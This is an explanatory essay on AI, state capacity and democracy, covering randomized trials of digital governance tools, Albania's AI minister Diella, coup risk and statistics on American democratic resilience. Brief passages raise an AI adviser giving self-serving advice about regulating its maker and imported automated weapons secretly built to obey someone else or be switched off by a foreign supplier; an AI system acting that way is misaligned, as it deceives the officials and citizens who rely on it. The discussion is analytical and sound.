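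According to the leapfrog argument, a country with few old systems can go straight to the newest ones. Fewer than one adult in fifty had a landline in much of sub-Saharan Africa, yet mobile networks reached about half the region's adults within two decades. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026) applies this argument to governments, which could design their tax offices and clinics around AI instead of adding it to decades-old software. The institute, which advises governments, compares such countries to late nineteenth-century Germany and Japan. Both caught up by adopting other people's inventions and reorganising the state to use them.

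Germany and Japan are good examples of late adopters building capable states, but not of late adopters becoming democratic, because both had strong bureaucracies and armies long before voters could reliably control them.

### Advice a leader could trust

A president who wants honest advice may struggle to get it even with plenty of experts. Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours how AI advisers might have changed the COVID-19 pandemic. Local officials in Wuhan may have had reason to play down the outbreak to protect their careers. An AI system working for the national leadership could have read the conflicting reports from below and forecast the harm of doing nothing. An official who followed its advice could have cited it if his superiors later blamed him.

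Shulman points out that leaders often fail to carry out a policy because they can't find enough people who are both expert and trustworthy to oversee each step. Nineteenth-century American presidents dealt with a similar problem by giving customs jobs to friends of friends. A leader with capable AI advisers would have less need to rely on such connections. Shulman was talking mainly about powerful states such as China and the United States, but his argument applies at least as well to weak ones.

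Knowing whether to trust an AI adviser is harder. As Shulman says, a politician who asked ChatGPT how to regulate its maker would have reason to doubt the answer. He proposes that rival parties train or inspect their own models and reward them for accurate predictions. If models built by political enemies gave the same answer, people who understood nothing about AI could still believe it, much as they can believe an estimate of the dinosaurs' age because scientists of different religions agree on it.

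Letting rival parties inspect a government's AI works best where the opposition can afford its own computer scientists. In a weak state, the government might buy one system from a foreign company and be the only party able to inspect it. Shulman also worries that a regime might use AI to make its officials more loyal and end up with leaders who believe its propaganda.

Good advice also serves whatever goal a leader has. Shulman expects advisers to show politicians that effective policies, such as faster vaccines, will help them win re-election. This requires that voters can remove a government that fails. Where a president stays in office by buying votes or miscounting them, an accurate adviser might tell him to spend less on vaccines and more on the officials who count the votes.

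### Digital tools that worked

#### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment scheme promised households up to 100 days of paid work a year. Officials could steal from it by claiming wages for work nobody had done or by keeping part of a worker's pay. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced cards linked to fingerprints, so that only the worker could collect the money.

For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar worked with the government to introduce the cards in random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. About two years later, workers' weekly earnings from the scheme were 24 percent higher in areas that received the cards early, although the government spent no more. The share of money that went missing fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31 percent. Only about half of the payments in those areas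 used the new system, so full adoption might have achieved more.

The government nearly scrapped the cards because senior politicians mostly heard complaints about them, some from local officials who had lost income. In the researchers' survey, about nine in ten users preferred the cards, and this result helped persuade the government to keep them.

In the Indian state of Jharkhand, the same three economists studied fingerprint checks for subsidised food in an experiment covering 15 million people. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and they reduced benefits by 10 percent for people who had not previously registered an identity number. Theft fell sharply only when the government began using the transaction records to decide how much grain each shop should receive, but families also received less food.

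#### Tablets for tax collectors in Ghana

Many Ghanaian properties have no clear street address, which makes it hard to deliver tax bills and collect the money. In *Technology and Tax Capacity* (2022), James Dzansi, Anders Jensen and colleagues gave randomly chosen collectors in one large municipality a tablet that helped them locate properties. These collectors delivered 27 percent more bills and collected 103 percent more revenue than those without tablets.

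Those two numbers imply that revenue per delivered bill rose by about 60 percent, so finding more houses explains only part of the gain. The collectors also learned faster which households were able and willing to pay, and focused on them. This is efficient, but it rewards people who refuse to pay. Collectors with better information also know whom to ask for bribes, which the tablets can't record.

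#### Finding the poor in Togo

During the pandemic, Togo's government wanted to send cash to poor people but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues trained machine-learning models to estimate poverty from satellite images and records of mobile-phone use. The government used the estimates to choose recipients in the country's poorest areas and paid them through their phones.

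The researchers checked the estimates against surveys of people's living standards. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022) found that the method wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered. But the method would have wrongly excluded 9 to 35 percent more than methods based on a complete register of households, which Togo lacked.

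Better aid did not make Togo more democratic. The Gnassingbé family has held power since 1967. A new constitution in 2024 moved executive power from the presidency to a post without term limits, and Faure Gnassingbé took that post in 2025.

#### Calling farmers to check on officials

The simplest of these tools was the telephone. The Indian state of Telangana was giving nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers through local officials. In randomly chosen areas, it told these officials that it would measure their work by calling farmers. According to *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (2021), by Muralidharan, Niehaus, Sukhtankar and Jeffrey Weaver, this reduced the number of farmers who received nothing by 7.8 percent. The monitoring cost 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered.

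Language models that can converse in Telugu could make such calls even more cheaply and reach every farmer instead of a sample. This is probably one of the more promising uses of AI in weak states, because the information comes from people with a reason to report missing money and bypasses officials who might alter it.

### The nurses of Udaipur

Government nurses in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan often didn't come to work, so patients found their local health centre locked. In 2006, the district administration and a local charity, Seva Mandir, started a scheme to improve attendance. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, reports the results from about 100 centres, roughly half of which were randomly assigned to the scheme.

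Nurses in the scheme had to stamp a register several times a day with a machine that recorded the date and time. Seva Mandir collected the registers and passed the results to the administration, which had promised to cut the pay of nurses who missed more than half of their monitored days. In the first months, attendance on monitored days was about 60 percent, roughly double the rate at the other centres.

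The nurses then began to claim more "exempt days", when they said meetings or other duties had kept them away, and their supervisors accepted the claims. An exempt day didn't count as an absence, so a nurse could stay at home and keep her full salary. Eighteen months after the scheme began, the machines were still working, but the scheme had no effect on attendance.

Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan had tested a very similar idea in the same district. In *Incentives Work* (2012), teachers at small schools run by the charity Seva Mandir proved their attendance with time-stamped photographs, and absence fell from 42 to 21 percent. Unlike the health administration, which evidently stopped wanting its rule to work, Seva Mandir was committed to the rule. It paid the teachers according to the photographs and did not let them negotiate exemptions.

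Facial recognition might have detected a colleague stamping the register for an absent nurse, but it would not have saved the nurses' scheme, because the supervisors already knew who was absent. An AI system could also have flagged the sudden rise in exempt days, but the alert would have had to reach someone who had authority over the supervisors and was willing to use that authority.

Political competition may create that willingness. In *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (2016), Michael Callen, Saad Gulzar and colleagues tested a smartphone system for monitoring health inspectors in Punjab, Pakistan. Inspections almost doubled overall, but the gains were mostly in constituencies with competitive elections. Doctors who personally knew their local politician were also absent more often. Politicians with safe seats could apparently hand out jobs that required little work without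 losing office. If so, democracy helps make monitoring effective, and AI monitoring might have the least effect where elected politicians are hardest to remove.

### Language models in classrooms and clinics

Newer trials use language models to advise or teach people directly. The Center for Global Development's *Why AI Is Eating the Policy World* covers three in schools. In Nigeria's Edo State, pupils' English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations after 13 hours with an AI tutor, enough to move an average pupil past about 9 percent of the others. Ghanaian pupils gained 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics from 30 hours, and pupils in Sierra Leone gained 0.28 from 12 hours in class. Some of these pupils also received extra teaching after school, which tends to help with or without AI.

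In Kenya, clinicians who used a language model to check their decisions for several months made 14 percent fewer recommendations that put patients at critical risk. Language models also answered clinical questions better than Rwandan doctors in a simulation, but knowing the right answer is only part of treating a patient. Research by Jason Abaluck and colleagues, which the Center for Global Development also cites, found limited benefit in an early real-world deployment.

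The blog Under Development argues that a lack of knowledge is often not what holds poor countries back. Five-year survival from breast cancer is around 90 percent in the United States and 40 percent in South Africa. Finding tumours earlier with AI would do little to close this gap where patients can't get chemotherapy or radiotherapy. A midwife with an AI-enabled ultrasound can detect a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs a surgeon within reach. AI may also work badly on groups that rarely appear in its training data. In one South African screening study, a tuberculosis model that had passed tests elsewhere flagged only about a quarter of the abnormal X-rays.

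Leapfrogging has the same weakness. Mobile networks let people skip landlines because they did the same job without wires, but AI needs electricity, which about 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa lack. It also needs digital records, and in a 2024 survey only 5 percent of doctors in Bangladesh kept them. The optimists largely accept this. The World Bank expects AI to work best where infrastructure, schools and institutions are already good, and the Tony Blair Institute warns governments against running pilots they cannot expand. They disagree with the sceptics mostly about how quickly governments can build what is missing.

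None of these trials put a language model in charge of a tax office, a court or a ministry's spending. Albania has announced plans that come closer to doing so.

### Diella, Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use government services online. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister who would oversee all public procurement. According to Tirana Times (2025), he promised that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption". The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so legally it had no authority separate from his. Opposition members banged on their desks when Rama presented it to parliament, and the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes.

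The National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella and runs the government's digital systems, soon came under investigation. In December 2025, prosecutors placed its director and deputy director under house arrest. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that prosecutors accused senior agency officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They also suspected that someone had kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against the agency's tenders. Courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but had not yet indicted anyone, and the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect ones.

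Software that ranks bids can't help an honest company whose owner has withdrawn out of fear. It also works from a description of what the government wants to buy, and an official can write that description so that only a friend's company qualifies. Diella might detect such a pattern if it could compare thousands of tenders, but the agency under investigation would have controlled the system that detected it.

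People uncovered the alleged scheme. Albania created a special prosecution unit in 2019, and Koha reported that European Union officials credited it with good results against high-level corruption. The unit could investigate an agency that answers to the prime minister, whereas an AI system run by that agency was unlikely to do so.

Albanian officials have given conflicting dates for using AI in procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reported that the economy minister was aiming for the autumn of the following year. In October 2026, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported that it would start that autumn. By mid-November, Rama was saying only that the government was ready to begin building the new electronic system. According to his account in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të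 Përqendruar*, Diella will collect information about bidders from more than 40 public registers and oversee the writing of specifications and the evaluation of offers. It was still "being prepared" for this work, and people will continue to make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

Rama also gave figures for improvements that did not depend on Diella. Contracts negotiated without competition fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. In 2025, 23 percent of Albanian contracts attracted a single bid, compared with 32 percent in the European Union. These figures are encouraging, but a rigged tender can have several bidders if some of them only pretend to compete.

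### Looking like a capable state

*Looking Like a State* (2013), by Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, uses the term "isomorphic mimicry" for reforms that copy the appearance of good government without its substance. A government may pass a model anti-corruption law or open an audit office because donors and investors reward it for doing so, much as some harmless snakes gain protection from having the bright bands of a venomous species. The office may have a building, a website and a director but never challenge a minister. Uganda once received nearly full marks from the organisation Global Integrity for its anti-corruption laws and far lower marks for applying them.

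AI makes it easier to imitate a working institution, and makes the imitation more impressive. A ministry that can't audit its own accounts can now publish fluent audit reports, which donors may find harder to dismiss than an empty office. Albania's Diella is an example so far, because it has had a minister's title for more than a year without a procurement system to run. That could change if Albania builds the system and lets outsiders check its results.

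Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) concludes that tools for tax collection, fraud detection and procurement depend on strong institutions and do not create them. The researchers argue that tax software achieves little if nobody dares to collect from powerful families. They want funders to look for evidence of political will before paying for such tools.

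In the road example, software raised the chance of catching a cheating contractor to 55 percent and the expected fine to $55,000. If contractors have friends in the ministry and it collects only one fine in four, the expected fine drops to $13,750 and cheating pays again. However good the software was, the ministry would have to collect at least 36 percent of its fines before the software deterred an ordinary contractor.

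Rethink Priorities also draws on the sociologist Peter Evans, who studied how South Korea and Taiwan became rich. Their officials were independent enough to refuse favours but kept close ties with companies, so they knew what industry needed. Automating decisions might reduce favours, but it would not create the trust between officials and business owners, which took decades to develop.

The trials suggest that this conclusion is somewhat too strong. Andhra Pradesh was losing almost a third of the scheme's wages, and Togo had no list of its poor, yet simple technology helped in both places because senior leaders wanted the money to arrive. Leaders can have that political will even when the state is weak in almost every other way, and technology can then strengthen their control over their subordinates. It doesn't give citizens comparable control over the leaders. Rethink Priorities has a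 much stronger argument about corruption at the top, where the people who would have to enforce the rules are the ones breaking them.

### Better services, stronger states and more democratic ones

The table separates three improvements that people often treat as one. Citizens receive better services, a stronger state can carry out more of its decisions, and a more democratic state gives citizens more control over those decisions.

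| Tool | Main result | What improved |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cards, Andhra Pradesh | Workers' earnings from the scheme up 24% | Service and state |
| Tablets, Ghana | Revenue up 103% | State |
| Phone data, Togo | 4–21% fewer poor people wrongly excluded | Service |
| Time stamps for nurses, Rajasthan | No effect after 18 months | Neither |
| AI tutors, three African countries | Scores up 0.23 to 0.37 standard deviations | Service |

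None of these studies measured whether elections became fairer or courts more independent, but researchers have tested technology against election fraud elsewhere. During voting in Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, Michael Callen and James Long had letters delivered to the managers of randomly chosen polling centres, warning them that someone would photograph the vote tallies and compare them with the national count. *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud* (2015) reports that the letters reduced the theft of election materials by about 60 percent and votes for candidates with powerful connections by about 25 percent.

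In Kenya's 2022 election, the electoral commission published the results forms from more than 46,000 polling stations, and journalists and volunteers added them up. AI could extend this kind of check by reading photographs of every tally within hours. But the check depends on officials being willing to publish the forms, and a government that planned to steal an election would have strong reasons not to publish them.

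Citizens might also demand more from a stronger state. Jonathan Weigel studied the first large property tax campaign in a Congolese city, which sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) found that residents of those neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 percent. This gives some reason to hope that tablets like those in Ghana will eventually make governments more accountable.

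The effect of taxation on people's demands of government may depend on whether they notice the tax, however. A collector at the door is hard to ignore. An AI system that quietly deducted a small amount from every mobile payment could raise more money and provoke fewer demands. Rulers once granted councils partly because they needed people to tell them what they earned, and such a system would remove that need. Countries that gain one before they have an independent legislature are most at risk.

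The World Bank chapter *AI's Political Impact* predicts that AI will strengthen accountability where the rule of law is strong and amplify authoritarian tendencies where institutions are weak. Countries with weak institutions, which have the most to gain from better services, would therefore be the least likely to see the democratic benefits.

### Coups in weak states

Unpaid soldiers are dangerous to a government, and digital payments can help ensure that they get their wages. In 2009, a few dozen Afghan police officers began receiving their salaries by mobile phone instead of in cash from their commanders. Dan Rice and Guy Filippelli report in *One Cell Phone at a Time* (2010) that some thought they had received a raise of about 30 percent, because nobody had taken a cut before the money reached them. AI could also help by finding soldiers on the payroll who don't exist. If AI also made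 countries richer, coups should become rarer. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990) that coups are far more common in poor countries.

Surveillance could also expose plotters earlier. Weak states can already buy it, while robot armies are still some way off, so AI will probably make coups somewhat less likely in the near term. That would protect presidents who had stopped holding fair elections as much as decent elected ones. Where only soldiers could still remove a leader, having fewer coups might just prolong dictatorships.

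A more capable state is also a more valuable target for a coup. Suppose plotters have a 30 percent chance of success, gain 100 points if they win and lose 50 if they fail. They would lose 5 points on average, so they don't try. If better tax collection doubled the prize, they would gain 25 points on average, and the government would have to cut their chance of success to below 20 percent to deter them again. Demand for AI hardware could also raise the prize in countries where soldiers can seize mines. Rethink Priorities points out that rare earth mining boomed in Myanmar after the 2021 coup and helped finance the military regime.

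Weak states would also find it harder to control who commands automated weapons. They have few specialists who could check whether an imported system was secretly designed to obey someone else, and a foreign supplier might be able to switch it off. A president who feared his army might give the best systems to a small guard unit he trusted, but such a unit could also turn against him. In Niger in July 2023, the commander of the presidential guard overthrew the president.

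## Statistics and expert ratings on how safe American democracy is

Leaving AI aside, the country's wealth is the main statistical reason to think American democracy is safe. Researchers know of no democracy even half as rich as the United States that has broken down. By contrast, Niger was one of the world's poorest countries when soldiers ended its democracy in 2023. Yet the experts who rate democracies have marked the United States down sharply since 2024. Both the statistics and the ratings can be right, because a democracy can lose much of its quality without ending.

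### Rich democracies rarely fall

*Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) followed 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years with incomes above $6,055 per person in 1985 dollars (roughly $18,000 today), and none of them fell. Argentina's income was $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before a coup there. Of the 69 democracies in poorer countries, 39 fell.

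The risk declined steadily as incomes rose. A democracy with an income below $1,000 had a 12.5 percent chance of falling in any year, and one with an income between $4,001 and $5,000 had a 1.9 percent chance. Recessions often brought down poor democracies, but rich ones went through a combined 252 years of shrinking incomes without a single collapse.

Przeworski and Limongi found little sign that wealth turns dictatorships into democracies. Wealth seems mainly to help existing democracies survive, which is the finding relevant to the United States. But they classified each country as either a democracy or a dictatorship, so a country whose president weakened the courts but could lose an election would still have counted as a democracy.

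Several democracies have since failed at incomes above the old threshold, which would be roughly $13,000 in 2011 prices. *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021) lists the richest failures according to different rating projects, including Turkey in 2018 at an income of $19,000, Malaysia in 2014 at $22,000 and Hungary in 2018 at $26,000, all in 2011 prices. A higher threshold still holds, and American income, at $55,000 in 2018, is far above that of any known failure. But because researchers have to raise the threshold after each exception, it gives less reason for confidence than a fixed one would.

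Age also seems to protect democracies. Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman found no democracy that had failed after more than 52 years. He cites research by Milan Svolik showing that a democracy becomes much safer after about 20 years. In 2018, American democracy was 218 years old according to Polity, a project that rates political competition and limits on the executive. It was 98 years old according to V-Dem, which starts counting after women won the vote. If it began only after the civil rights victories of the 1960s, it was about 50.

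### Putting a number on the risk

Treisman used a survival model to estimate a democracy's chance of failing within the next year from its income, growth, age, past breakdowns and other factors. For a country like the United States, he estimated a yearly risk of failure of 0.04 percent using Polity's ratings and 0.07 percent using V-Dem's. The yearly risk of losing a "Free" rating from the American organisation Freedom House was 0.6 percent. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to fail than the United States in 2018.

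Small differences in yearly risk become important over decades. The table assumes that the risk stays constant.

| Yearly risk | Source of the figure | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | Treisman, Polity ratings | 99% | 98% |
| 0.07% | Treisman, V-Dem ratings | 99% | 97% |
| 0.1% | Invented example | 98% | 95% |
| 0.4% | About the highest risk that fits 736 years without a failure | 92% | 82% |
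| 0.6% | Treisman, Freedom House ratings | 89% | 74% |
| 1% | Invented example | 82% | 61% |

A record of no failures doesn't rule out the risk in the 0.4 percent row. If rich democracies had that risk of failing each year, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 736 years. Treisman's much lower estimates extend a pattern found mostly in poorer and younger democracies to a country unlike any that has failed. His model ranks countries by risk reasonably well. Using only earlier data, it placed four of the seven electoral democracies that failed in 2019 and 2020 among the 20 most at risk. But that result doesn't test whether the yearly risk for the safest countries is 0.04 or 0.4 percent.

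Treisman again judged an American breakdown extremely unlikely in the published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). Jason Brownlee and Kenny Miao reached a similar conclusion about rich democracies in *Why Democracies Survive* (2022), according to *Democratic Resilience in the United States*. But in *The Danger is Real* (2022), Mounk accused Brownlee and Miao of trying to revive a consensus that other scholars had abandoned for good reason.

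### Once a decline has begun

Wealth may no longer protect a democracy that has started to decline. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) studied avoiding a decline and surviving one as separate problems. They used V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted a decline once a country's score had fallen by at least 0.1 in total. Between 1900 and 2019, 96 such declines began in democracies. Of the 84 that had ended, only 19 stopped before democracy broke down.

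Richer democracies were somewhat less likely to start declining, although the evidence was fairly weak. Once a decline had begun, income made no measurable difference. Strong courts and long experience of democracy helped both before and after a decline began. Democratic neighbours helped only after it began, which favours the United States because its region includes Canada and western Europe.

The 77 percent breakdown rate among declining democracies is a poor estimate of the current risk to American democracy. Few of those democracies were as rich or as old as the United States, so Boese and colleagues could easily have missed any protective effect of wealth. Their count also leaves out countries that recovered before losing 0.1, so it overstates how often declines end in breakdown. They had also already recorded a decline in the United States, beginning in 2016, which American democracy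 survived.

Treisman's own model implies a smaller adjustment, because it includes each country's current rating. In his estimates using V-Dem data, a fall of 0.1 in the electoral democracy index multiplies the yearly risk by about 3.6. That would raise the risk from 0.07 to about 0.25 percent and lower the chance of lasting 20 years from 99 to 95 percent. The true risk is probably higher, since a president who has begun to remove checks on his power may well continue. But neither data set contains enough rich democracies in decline to estimate how much higher.

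Nord and Lindberg (2025) are more hopeful about countries that resist early. They found that democracies often recover after a decline, and that acting within one electoral cycle, or about four to six years, seems critical.

### Why some scholars think the United States is fragile

#### A powerful president and disciplined parties

In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), the political scientist Juan Linz argued that presidential systems are more likely to break down than parliamentary ones. Voters elect the president and the legislature separately, so each can claim to speak for the people when they disagree. A parliament can replace a failing prime minister in a day, while a president usually stays until the end of a fixed term. The presidency also can't be shared, so losing it is more frightening. Boese and colleagues note that some scholars consider the United States the only long-lasting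 presidential democracy.

In four of Treisman's five main models, presidential democracies had a 20 to 30 percent higher risk than others, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero difference. José Antonio Cheibub has argued that presidential democracies fail more often because many of them replaced military dictatorships whose officers were still ready to intervene. That explanation would not apply to the United States. Parliamentary systems have a weakness too, since a prime minister with a large majority can change the rules very quickly, as Viktor Orbán did in Hungary after 2010.

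Linz thought the United States had avoided the breakdowns common in other presidential democracies partly because its parties were loose coalitions. A president could find allies in the other party, and members of his own party often opposed him. American parties are now much more disciplined, so the country has lost one of the things Linz thought made its presidential system safe.

#### Polarisation

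Polarisation makes it harder for voters to punish their own side. A voter who dislikes a governor's attack on the courts may still vote for him if she thinks the other party would ruin the country. In a 2020 study of American voters, Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik found that only a small fraction put democratic principles ahead of party and policy when choosing between candidates.

Treisman had to leave polarisation out of his model because he could not find a reliable measure. In the V-Dem ratings he considered, the United States was more polarised in 2020 than Rwanda was in 1994, the year of the genocide. His low estimate of American risk therefore does not account for polarisation, one of the weaknesses that worry people most.

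*The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* lists four threats that can cause democratic backsliding: polarisation, conflict over who belongs to the political community, economic inequality and executive aggrandizement. The evidence that inequality is a threat is weak, since Treisman found no link between income inequality and the failure of democracies.

#### Elections on a tilted field

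In *The Path to American Authoritarianism* (2025), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way predicted that the United States would move toward what they call competitive authoritarianism. Opposition parties in such a system are legal and can win, but the government uses prosecutors, tax officials and regulators to punish its opponents. A business owner might stop donating to the opposition after his company is investigated, even if the investigators find nothing. Elections would still be contested, but the opposition would have less money and fewer friendly news organisations.

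A competitive authoritarian system could develop without any of the events that Przeworski and Limongi counted as the end of a democracy. It is also less final than a dictatorship, because governments in such systems sometimes lose elections and leave office.

### Fifty election systems and the courts

More than 10,000 state and local offices run American elections, so a president can't change a national result by replacing one election commission. This system came under unusual pressure before the November 2026 midterms. According to CIVICUS's *USA* (2026), the federal government had collected voter data, run error-prone citizenship checks and tried to restrict voting by mail. Local election officials had faced threats, and armed agents had questioned voters.

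The governing party still lost the midterm, with Democrats winning the House, the Senate and many governorships. In *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break*, McFaul (2026) expects these wins to defeat any further attempt to undermine democratic institutions in the next two years. In *What the midterm showed about American democracy* (Sides and Lee, 2026), the political scientist Frances Lee says turnout was the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century. Donald Trump accepted the overall result, and losing candidates generally conceded.

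Redrawing districts didn't protect the Republicans either. In North Carolina, they had drawn a map meant to give them 11 of 14 House seats, but Democrats appeared to have won 10. To win more districts, a party has to spread its voters more thinly. A party with 55 percent support in each of 11 districts would win them all in a normal year but lose them all if 6 percent of voters changed sides.

The midterms are good evidence that the president's party could not fix a national election in 2026, but weaker evidence about 2028. Trump's approval rating was in the mid to upper 30s, and the Democrats won by a wide margin. A president would have more to gain from disputing a close election for his own office, and he would need to change the result in only a few states. Okafor (2026) argues in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy* that American democracy is still "in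 the red" despite the result.

Federalism also protects opposition between elections, because a party that loses power in Washington can still govern states, raise money and bring lawsuits. But it does not guarantee democracy within each state; Southern states excluded Black voters for more than half a century.

Of these protections, courts have the best statistical support. Boese and colleagues found that independent courts helped democracies at both stages, but they found no clear effect for legislatures, which is a reason not to put too much hope in a change of control in Congress. The finding on courts also makes the current condition of American courts important. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), a report on the July survey by Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, found that at least three in four experts considered several recent Supreme Court decisions threats to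 democracy. One of these, *Trump v. Slaughter*, removed the legal protection that kept presidents from dismissing the leaders of independent agencies. UCLA School of Law's *Legal experts say rule of law has hit its lowest point* (2026) reports that federal judges, leading lawyers and law professors also saw executive overreach and politicised law enforcement.

### How experts rate American democracy now

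Three regular ratings agree that American democracy has declined since 2024, but not on how far.

| Organisation | How it rates countries | Latest score | Earlier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Combines the answers of country specialists | 0.57 out of 1 for 2025 | 0.75 for 2024 |
| Freedom House | Analysts, advisers and staff agree on a score | 81 out of 100 for 2025 | 84 for 2024, 93 for 2005 |
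| Bright Line Watch | Averages the scores of 568 political scientists | 60 out of 100 in July 2026 | 67 in November 2024, 53 in April 2025 |

V-Dem ranked the United States 51st of 179 countries for 2025, and no other country's score fell even half as far that year. Nord and colleagues no longer count it as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. They still count it as an electoral democracy, which has free and fair elections but lacks strong enough limits on the government. It is unusual for a country to stop being a liberal democracy after so long. As of Treisman's 2021 draft, the longest-lived liberal democracy to have lost that status on V-Dem's scale was Portugal, after 44 years.

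Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) still rates the United States as Free, with 32 of 40 points for political rights and 49 of 60 for civil liberties. L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026) reported that the combined score put the country level with South Africa. Freedom House also covers areas such as religious belief and personal freedom, in which Americans have lost less, while V-Dem's liberal index gives more weight to limits on the executive. This probably explains much of why the US fell only 3 points out of 100 on Freedom House's scale but 0.18 on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1.

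In November 2026, Freedom House began a quarterly review of the United States. Its *US Democracy Tracker* (2026) classified government accountability and freedom of the media as of "serious concern" and elections as "under pressure". It covered developments up to mid-October, so it doesn't reflect the midterms.

Bright Line Watch's experts put the United States close to Mexico (60) and Poland (63), well below the United Kingdom (83) and Canada (88). When asked to choose a description, 55 percent said the country had free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power. Another 41 percent said it had unfair elections and weak checks, a description close to what Levitsky and Way predicted. But 94 percent were confident that their own state would count votes in the midterms as voters intended.

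The experts also expected the score to depend heavily on who wins the presidency in 2028. On average, they predicted a score of 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins, 67 if a Republican wins without Trump's endorsement, and 49 if a Republican wins with it. A further survey of 492 experts in October found that ratings had partly rebounded since early 2025.

### Are the experts too gloomy?

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, question whether expert ratings measure democracy or the raters' mood. They instead collected facts that anyone can check, such as how often governments lose elections and by how much, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline over the past decade.

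Little and Meng offer one possible explanation for the difference between expert ratings and statistics, which is that experts who read about democratic decline every day may score the same facts more harshly in 2025 than they would have in 2005. Another is that leaders have adopted subtler methods of weakening democracy, which would not change the facts that researchers can count.

Defenders of the ratings reply that counting facts also takes judgement. Someone has to decide, for example, whether the police killed a journalist because of his reporting. They also say that V-Dem has tested whether its experts have become more pessimistic in general and found no sign of it. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) says that experts may be biased, but that objective measures can miss forms of erosion that are hard to count.

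In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observed facts to predict the scores that experts would give. If the experts had only become gloomier, the predicted scores would have stayed level while the actual scores fell. The predicted scores also fell, but the decline began later and was smaller than in some of the original ratings. Experts therefore seem to have exaggerated a real worldwide decline. Treisman also thinks the public discussion is too alarmist, and he attributes most of the decline to democracies that are poor or have new institutions.

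This dispute is mostly about world averages, and the United States is neither a poor country nor a new democracy. American experts may still be biased, since most political scientists at American universities lean toward the Democrats. Bright Line Watch adjusts their forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. But their ratings of American democracy rose by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026, while Trump was still president, which simple partisanship would not explain.

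Measures based on election results would probably have missed much of the American decline, because the governing party lost heavily in 2026. A useful compromise is to list specific warning signs in advance and check which occur. The forecasting site Metaculus listed 37 for 2025 and 2026, and Bright Line Watch reported that 11 had occurred by July, including mass pardons for people connected to the president and orders targeting his critics. Critics can dispute the choice of events much more easily than whether they happened.

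Checks on the American president have therefore probably weakened, though the exact size of the decline is uncertain. The figures for the fall, from 0.75 to 0.57, are more precise than the method can support.

### Would wealth still protect a highly automated democracy?

Taken literally, the statistics imply that AI would make American democracy safer by making the country richer. In Treisman's Polity model, doubling a country's income per person lowers its yearly risk of breakdown by about a third, and multiplying it by ten lowers the risk by about three-quarters. The model doesn't account for how income is distributed, so the estimated risk would fall just as much if AI made the country ten times richer and all the gains went to a few owners.

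Whether wealth from AI would protect democracy depends on why wealth protects it at all. Przeworski and Limongi suggest that seizing power is less tempting in a rich country because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, and because rebuilding what the fight destroyed would take longer. If so, wealth from AI should still protect democracy, at least against people who want power for money.

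A different explanation is that rich countries need educated workers. As an economy becomes more complex, managers need employees to cooperate and use their own judgement, so a government can't run the economy by command. Treisman also cites research suggesting that educated, well-connected citizens are better at watching their leaders and resisting a seizure of power. If AI replaced these workers, this protection would weaken even as the country became richer.

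Przeworski and Limongi compared income with schooling and found that both were associated with the survival of democracy, but income had a much stronger effect. That counts against the idea that wealth matters only because it pays for education. But almost every rich democracy between 1950 and 1990 needed its workers, so the comparison can't show whether that need is why rich democracies survive. Przeworski and Limongi also left out six countries that got at least half their revenue from oil. Those countries might have shown what happens when a rich government doesn't depend on most people's work.

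In the models where Treisman included oil and gas income, countries with more of it were more likely to lose Freedom House's "Free" rating, but he found no clear effect on the other measures. These results and the earlier finding that resource income does little to bring down existing democracies give some reason for hope. However, oil states still needed people as police and soldiers, whom advanced AI might replace.

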